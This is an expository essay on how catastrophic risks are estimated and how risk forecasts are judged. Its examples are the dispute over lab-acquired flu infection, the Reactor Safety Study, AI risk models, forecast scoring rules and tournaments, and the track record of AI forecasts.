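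The two reductions of 100 contribute most to the gap, though no single factor explains all of it. Together they account for a factor of 10,000, and no other adjustment exceeds 10. They are also poorly supported. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) use clinical data to estimate that vaccination and drugs make a worker less infectious by a factor of 5 to 8. They found no data for the quarantine figure.

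Both reductions also depend on somebody noticing that a worker may have caught the virus. Suppose quarantine cuts the risk of spread a hundredfold, but one infection in 20 goes unnoticed. The remaining risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6% of the original, so quarantine has reduced the risk about 17-fold. Even a perfect quarantine could not reduce it more than 20-fold. Fouchier multiplied the factors as if the safeguards fail independently, but one unnoticed accident can make both the drug and the quarantine fail. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three then-recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe.

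A newer simulation suggests how much prompt isolation can achieve. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) modelled a virus resembling early Covid-19 in a community of 1,000 people, 20 of whom worked in a laboratory. Without routine testing, one infected worker had a 42% chance of starting an outbreak of at least 50 infections. Testing staff five times a week, with 80% sensitivity and isolation a day after a positive result, reduced the chance to 12%, a 3.5-fold reduction. Flu may be easier to contain, and Fouchier's workers would have gone into quarantine after a known exposure without waiting for a test. Even so, the result makes a hundredfold reduction look optimistic.

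Fouchier had a point that the average infection rate across many US laboratories is a poor guide to a laboratory with unusually strict precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed better containment and vaccination as reasons why their figure might be too high. They replied that the figure already reflects vaccination and prompt treatment for many pathogens, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice. They also noted that their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other biosafety levels, which makes the infection rate at level 3 look lower than it was. Fouchier also made a statistical error in handling the record of zero viral infections. When an event has not happened in *n* laboratory-years, the 95% confidence interval for its annual rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*, three times the limit he used.

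Nobody in the exchange was neutral. Fouchier did the research and received funding for it. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly supported a moratorium, and they asked for a formal assessment by people with no personal stake in the result.

Even a correct figure for one laboratory would not have given the total risk, because the world had several. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated the chance of at least one infection as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*yn*), where *p* is the annual chance of an infection in one laboratory, *n* the number of laboratories and *y* the number of years. For 30 laboratories working for 10 years, the US average of 0.2% gives a 45% chance, while Fouchier's estimate of one in a million gives 0.03%. Klotz then assumed that an infection would have a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, which would kill 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's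 infection rate, this gives 4,200 expected deaths over the decade. Replacing the 10% with Fouchier's highest estimate for spread reduces that to about one. A policymaker trying to resolve the dispute would therefore learn most by studying what happens after a worker becomes infected.

### The funding pause

Restrictions on this research began before the 0.01% to 0.1% estimate was published. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop the most controversial experiments for 60 days, and extended the pause to about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had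 made an earlier version of the risk argument that May in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, warning that even a moderate research programme would pose substantial risks to human life. But the estimate itself came out in December 2014, as a defence of a pause already in force. An article in Scientific American also cited it when warning that such experiments put the world's population at risk.

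Before deciding what to do next, the government commissioned an assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Its 2016 report mostly compared altered viruses with natural strains. Fouchier and his critics had disagreed about the absolute probability of a pandemic, and the report did not settle it because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

The government replaced the pause in December 2017 with a review of individual projects, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. The review applied to research that would enhance a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until a stricter policy was ready.

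### Allowing for a mistake in the model

Fouchier's 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. A number that extreme says more about the assumptions than about the laboratory, since the chance that one of them is wrong must be far greater than 3 in 100 billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

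P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A risk model gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full formula also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk in that case. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability rises to just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

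The table applies the same formula to other estimates. The values in its middle columns are illustrative, except in the top row.

| Estimate | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (Ord and colleagues) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year (Fouchier) | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 8.2% |
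| 95% | 20% | 5% | 77% |

Fouchier's estimate rises more than 30,000-fold, even though the correction assumes a 99% chance that his argument is sound and uses Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure for the remaining 1%. The 10% estimate barely changes. A near-certain forecast of disaster becomes less certain, so the correction counts against extreme confidence in either direction. It also applies to claims that a catastrophe is impossible, because they assume that current beliefs are correct.

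Ord and colleagues judge how often arguments fail by looking separately at the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. Calculation errors alone are common. They cite a check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, and a 2007 estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Assuming a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is therefore generous to most reports. An independent argument that reaches the same conclusion reduces the chance that a flaw matters, because both arguments would have to be wrong.

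Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the formula. As they point out, no model can provide the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is wrong. Both have to come from judgement. Anyone who uses a very small probability to argue that a technology is safe therefore relies on judgement as much as someone who warns of a 10% chance of extinction.

### The Reactor Safety Study

An early dispute about a nuclear risk model concerned how much confidence it deserved. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the danger from accidents at commercial nuclear power stations. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team could not estimate the risk just by counting accidents, because commercial reactors of the relevant types had run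 for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted its fuel. By the rule of 3/*n*, that record could rule out, with 95% confidence, only meltdown rates above 1.5% a year for each reactor.

The team therefore broke accidents into smaller events. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. With a probability for each event, engineers can calculate the probability of an accident that has never occurred. Rasmussen's team concluded that, with 100 reactors in operation, a person's annual chance of dying in a nuclear accident would be 1 in 5 billion. They gave the uncertainty in their accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

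Critics attacked the calculations, and the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but concluded that the margins of error were "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the original team had not adequately accounted for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

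Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a power cut that stops both, the chance is about 1 in 900. The second pump still helps, but much less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Fouchier's safeguards have the same weakness when nobody notices an infection.

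Other faults made the study too pessimistic. The team could not put a number on people's ability to improvise and gave no credit for it, although improvisation had helped to prevent worse damage during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s later *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the average estimate of risk was 12 times too high and the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. An estimate can thus exaggerate a danger and still greatly understate the uncertainty.

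Much of the trouble came from the summary, which Lewis and colleagues found was by far the most widely read part. It did not emphasise the uncertainty enough, so people had misused it to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. The Commission accepted their criticisms and told its staff to use such methods cautiously. But the model's ranking of what could go wrong deserved more trust than its overall probability. Two months after the Commission's response, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident restored the study's reputation, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the Commission's blog, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of coolant and operator error as important dangers. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the Commission was paying too little attention to those findings.

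### How AI risk models work in 2026

Researchers are now adapting these methods to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field after a workshop with 22 experts. They concentrated on people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI systems.

In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published an approach that starts with specific scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a company's network. The modellers estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They take a baseline from past incidents, then estimate how much AI changes each number. Suppose 100 groups each attack twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is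 $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $48 million a year, of which $28 million is due to AI.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, help to show how capable a system is at each stage. But test scores do not measure how often criminals will succeed, so the modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The modellers represent each answer as a range and run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. This produces a distribution of possible damage rather than a single figure.

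Jackson and several colleagues instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that influence it. They use it to estimate whether the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks has crossed a level at which a government or company should act, for example by pausing a system's release. Such a network can reflect that an AI system skilled at one stage of an attack is probably skilled at others. It becomes hard to manage as variables are added, and in its standard form it cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

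Jackson and colleagues report that most current models still treat their inputs as independent. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45, so estimating every relationship soon becomes impractical. But assuming independence can make a forecast too low. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which titotal traces to the assumption that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, or 1.6% overall. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones too, and Trump won. A model of an AI-assisted attack that multiplies the stages in this way will underestimate the danger for the same reason.

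An estimate can also leave out ways a technology might fail. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, although Lewis and colleagues warned that no such list is ever complete. A general-purpose AI system has far more possible uses and failures, and modellers can study only a few. Participants in the workshop therefore thought many current results might be lower bounds on the total risk. Such a result can justify a precaution if it is already high, but it cannot show that a system is safe, however low it is.

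Few experts know both AI and the relevant field, and the workshop left open whether superforecasters could replace them on technical questions. Some researchers use language models to simulate experts. In some studies the models' answers have closely tracked people's, but a model's estimate reflects its training data, and the model may resemble the system being assessed.

Validating these models is the hardest unsolved problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes these models cover have not happened. Jackson and colleagues propose testing individual parts of a model instead. In one kind of trial, researchers give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they perform. They can use the result to confirm or correct one number in a model of cyberattacks. For loss of control, which is central to Hubinger's fear, modellers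 have no comparable past cases to build scenarios from, and Jackson and colleagues offer no probability of extinction.

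## Scoring forecasts whose outcome is known

The outcomes of some shorter-range forecasts by people who warn of extinction are already known, but a forecaster's record on them is easy to misread. Forecasters can score well by answering easy questions, and the usual scores change little when they are wrong about rare disasters.

### How scoring works

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Here *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

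- The *Brier score* is (*f* − *x*)². It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, and someone who always answers 50% earns 0.25.
- The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is −ln(*f*) if the event happened and −ln(1 − *f*) if it did not.

Lower Brier and log scores are better. A forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The log scores are 0.11 and 2.30. The two rules differ most on extreme mistakes. A person who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. Later successes can lower their average Brier score, but their average log score will stay infinite.

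Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks rain has a 30% chance and states *f* can expect a Brier score of 0.3(1 − *f*)² + 0.7*f*², which is smallest when *f* is 0.3.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten. An invented example shows that calibration is only part of accuracy. Three people estimate the chance of rain on each of ten days, five with cloudy mornings and five with clear ones. It rains on three of the cloudy days.

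| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Ben | 60% if cloudy, 0% if clear | Yes | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Cara | 100% if cloudy, 0% if clear | No | 0.20 | Infinite |

Ann's calibration is perfect, but anyone who knew how often it rains could match it. Ben also picks out the days when rain is likely. Cara uses the same clue as Ben but is far too sure of it. She still ranks slightly ahead of Ann on the Brier score, but last on the log score.

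### Why a score needs a baseline

A Brier score means little without a comparison to the score from applying a simple rule to the same questions. Common rules are to predict no change, to give every event its past frequency, or to extend the recent trend. If only 5% of the events in question happened, for example, a person who answered 0% every time would score 0.05, which is close to the perfect score of 0.

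Experts sometimes do worse than even cruder rules. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports forecasts of whether repeats of five published experiments would confirm the original results. None of the repeats did. The researchers' mean Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. With only five experiments, bad luck may explain some of the gap.

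Whether a method looks impressive can also depend on the baseline. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tested a theory of opinion change on 60 survey questions. The theory's mean squared error was 29.7, against 32.7 for the benchmark chosen in advance, so the researchers counted it as a success. Extending past trends without any theory also gave an error of 29.7.

### Tetlock's political experts

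Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of expert forecasting in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The project ran for almost 20 years so that the outcomes would be known. For each question, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

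The study found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates, the past frequencies of events, when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant, at a rate that varied with region and subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reject the popular summary that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

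The economist Bryan Caplan thinks even this is harsh on the experts. Collins gives Caplan's reasons in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question offered three options, so the chimpanzee, which guesses at random, could not give an absurd answer such as growth of a million per cent. The questions were also hard, which gave the experts little chance to show their knowledge, and a group of Berkeley undergraduates did horribly on them. Collins replies that the experts should be compared with simple extrapolation rather than with chimpanzees or students, and that they measured up poorly against it.

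That result is a good reason to consult past frequencies before experts wherever such frequencies exist, as they do not for extinction.

### Social scientists in the first year of Covid-19

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a later test in which teams of researchers forecast 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and made forecasts for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months in, teams could revise their forecasts or join for the first time in a second tournament, and 120 teams took part.

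The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those of the past) and a straight-line trend. They also recruited 802 members of the public, who saw the same data in the first tournament.

| Comparison | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat all three mechanical methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
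| Measures on which at least one mechanical method did as well or better | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat the public | 4 of 12 | Not tested |

Beating all three methods is a strict test, because nobody knew beforehand which would do best. Scientists beat the average of the three methods on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. They were also forecasting through the start of a pandemic, when past data were an unusually poor guide. About 80% of participants had never made forecasts before, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*.

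Teams were more accurate if a member had published on the subject, if they combined disciplines, and if they used simple models based on past data. Confidence was no guide to accuracy, and *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) reports that the scientists were less confident than the public. A policymaker choosing among experts would therefore do better to ask what they have published and what data they used than how sure they are.

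A single good result is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a small trial with public health staff in England, also found little correlation between people's scores in two rounds, though only nine people took part in both.

### What a score can say about a disaster that never came

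In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If people are still here in 2100, the Brier scores for these forecasts will be 0.0009 and 0.000014. Answering 61% instead of 60% about one ordinary event that fails to happen worsens a score by about 14 times the difference between those two.

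A single disaster can overturn a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next ten years, and the others gave 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists have the better record over the 25 years to 2022, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have done worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. The specialists' good score may reflect better judgement or the world's good luck, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

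Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophic risks because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this penalty tempts an uncertain forecaster to report the top of their range. That overstates the effect, because a forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 2% gets the best expected log score by answering about 1%, the average of the two. This is half the top of the range and 100 times the bottom, but it is also the right probability to act on.

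### How many questions would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that no realistic track record could expose a forecaster who overstates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports that probability, and G does the same except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, or about a trillion for the better Brier score.

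These numbers depend on the assumptions that F and G answer different questions and that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. G's floor therefore matters on one question in a hundred, and the small loss in score it causes has to be detected against the random variation in both forecasters' scores on all the other questions. Given those assumptions, the argument is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor worked in orders of magnitude, and filling in the constants gives even larger numbers, about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

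But a tournament can ask everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every ordinary question, so the luck cancels out. The organisers can also ask only about rare events. Suppose F and G answer the same *N* questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, so that G answers 1% every time.

1. *G's average penalty.* If an event's true probability is *p*, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 0.01, this is 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033 per question.
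2. *The luck that hides it.* When an event does happen, G gains about 2 × (0.01 − *p*) on F, having given it the higher probability. These occasional gains account for nearly all the variation in the difference between the two scores. Its variance is about 0.01³/3, which makes the standard deviation about 0.00058.
3. *The number of questions.* F comes out ahead 95% of the time if the average penalty is 1.645 times the standard error, so that 0.000033 = 1.645 × 0.00058/√*N*. This gives an *N* of about 800.

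The last step assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is slightly wrong when only about four of the 800 events will happen. Treating the number that happen as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare events, raises the answer to about 1,000. The same calculation for the log score gives about 1,400.

| Questions | Needed under the log score | Needed under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
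| Different for each forecaster, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both, all probabilities | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

We can test G without a rival. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen. The chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so that outcome would count against the forecaster at the usual 5% level. For forecasts of 3%, 99 events are enough. The test detects large exaggerations more reliably than small ones. The chance that none of the 300 events happens is 74% if the true probability of each is 0.1%, but 22% if it is 0.5%.

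The arithmetic is therefore less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The harder problem is finding 300 independent events that resemble extinction by AI. Asking about the same danger once a year would take 300 years. Asking about AI disasters in 200 countries would not give 200 independent answers, because one failure could strike many of them at once. Organisers could use coups, bank failures and dam collapses instead, and a forecaster who gave 1% to hundreds of these and saw none happen would have shown a habit of exaggerating small risks. Whether that habit extends to AI would still be a matter of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster whose excellent record on elections would persuade nobody of an unsupported prediction that aliens will land within a year.

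Existing track records are of little help in judging forecasts of technology risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Success on such questions is very weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

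### Grading forecasters on each other

Some questions will never have a known answer to score forecasts against. For these, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose grading people on how well they predict each other. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their answer comes to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth can best predict its median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

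The method could be valuable for judging restrictions because it also works for counterfactuals. Nobody can observe the risk both with and without a ban, but two groups can forecast both.

It can fail if people settle on an easier answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They win only if all three agree, and they can agree on any of these numbers. To favour the careful answer, the method needs several assumptions:

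- Everyone knows that at least one participant will make a serious effort, and the prize is large enough to be worth the work.
- Serious effort leads different people towards the same answer.
- Nobody colludes with a friend in the other group.
- Useful information is likely to reach both groups. Otherwise a forecaster who knows something unusual does better by ignoring it.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to compete for a prize for accuracy, measured by Brier score, compete for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or enter a prize lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group.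 On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. Rewarding forecasters for matching the panel therefore motivated them about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, at least on questions less than a month ahead that a search engine could help with.

A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from Covid-19. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their median forecast of total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and the toll had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams shared this mistake,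 and reciprocal scoring rewards agreement whether or not the forecasts are right.

In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

The assumption about effort is the weakest one for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work brings anyone closer to the true risk of extinction when there is so little evidence to find. They add that the 2022 tournament on existential risk, which also rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, has published its medians. Future participants can start from those medians, and any agreement among them would then reflect that shared starting point.

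### From one year to twenty-five

Most scored forecasts cover months, while many forecasts of catastrophe cover decades. Long records would help to connect the two, but few exist. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into old long-range forecasts and found that they were often too vague to mark right or wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work.

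The best evidence comes from a side project of Tetlock's expert study. In 1988 and 1997 he asked a total of 47 forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last outcomes became known in 2022. The table compares the Brier scores of specialists with those of well-educated people from other fields.

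| Subject and period | Always "no change" | Always the true base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

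The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. Even so, specialists in proliferation had half its error after 25 years. They had given an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. They were also less prone to false alarms. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in borders and secession were no more accurate than non-specialists over any period, and errors on that subject grew two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation.

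This is thin but real evidence against the view that long-range forecasting is impossible, and it suggests that an early advantage can last where experts understand the causes. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from a small study of a fairly calm period. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero, so the study cannot show whether anyone could judge risks of 1% or less. The study also did not follow people who had already proved themselves on short-range questions, which would directly test whether superforecasters' skill lasts.

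The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war by 2047 and by 2097. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to see whether the more accurate forecasters answered differently from the rest, which would have been a reason to adjust the estimate. Proliferation specialists averaged 29% and 40%, and everyone else averaged 30% and 42%.

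## How forecasts about AI have fared

Warnings about AI usually combine a forecast of its abilities with a forecast of the harm that will follow. People can be right about one and wrong about the other, so the two track records need to be assessed separately. Since about 2020, most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low. Far fewer forecasts of harm have reached their predicted dates, and several of those were too high.

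### From too early to too late

AI's pioneers expected progress to be faster than it was. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both predictions appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which leaves out predictions that came true and so cannot show how common such errors were. In a broader analysis in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

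Surveys about specific achievements are easier to check. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared their median dates with what happened. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no bias in either direction. The only result outside the range they had given 90% odds was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

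Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group in summer 2022. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would reach the milestone so soon. AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. An AI program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected that in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey ended and reached five more, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

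Alexander suspects that many researchers had no worked-out view and gave whatever delay sounded reasonable. If "about six years" is the stock answer for a task that is hard but possible, people will give it in any year. The two surveys were six years apart, and the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between the shifts that a fixed date and a fixed delay would have produced. The 2016 group may have done well partly because progress happened to match the stock answers.

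Since then, the forecast dates have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have shifted in the same direction. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they repeatedly give new evidence too little weight.

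Forecasts built on explicit models can still be wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would have it. Her central date fell in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions have held up well, but the date now looks about 20 years too late. That assessment relies on current forecasts, because human-level AI does not yet exist.

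### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on existential risk closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made and discussed forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are good at forecasting the near future hold a particular view of the distant future.

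By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
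| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated all four results, and superforecasters were further off on each. These errors were not independent, because rapid progress in language models raised all four results, and anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to be wrong each time.

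Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, they forecast 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes a year respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

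Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit those algorithms. Someone who always predicted no change would have missed all four AI results but still matched the typical participant's overall accuracy.

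Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not of beating trend extrapolation. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median to a single specialist's forecast, even a senior specialist's.

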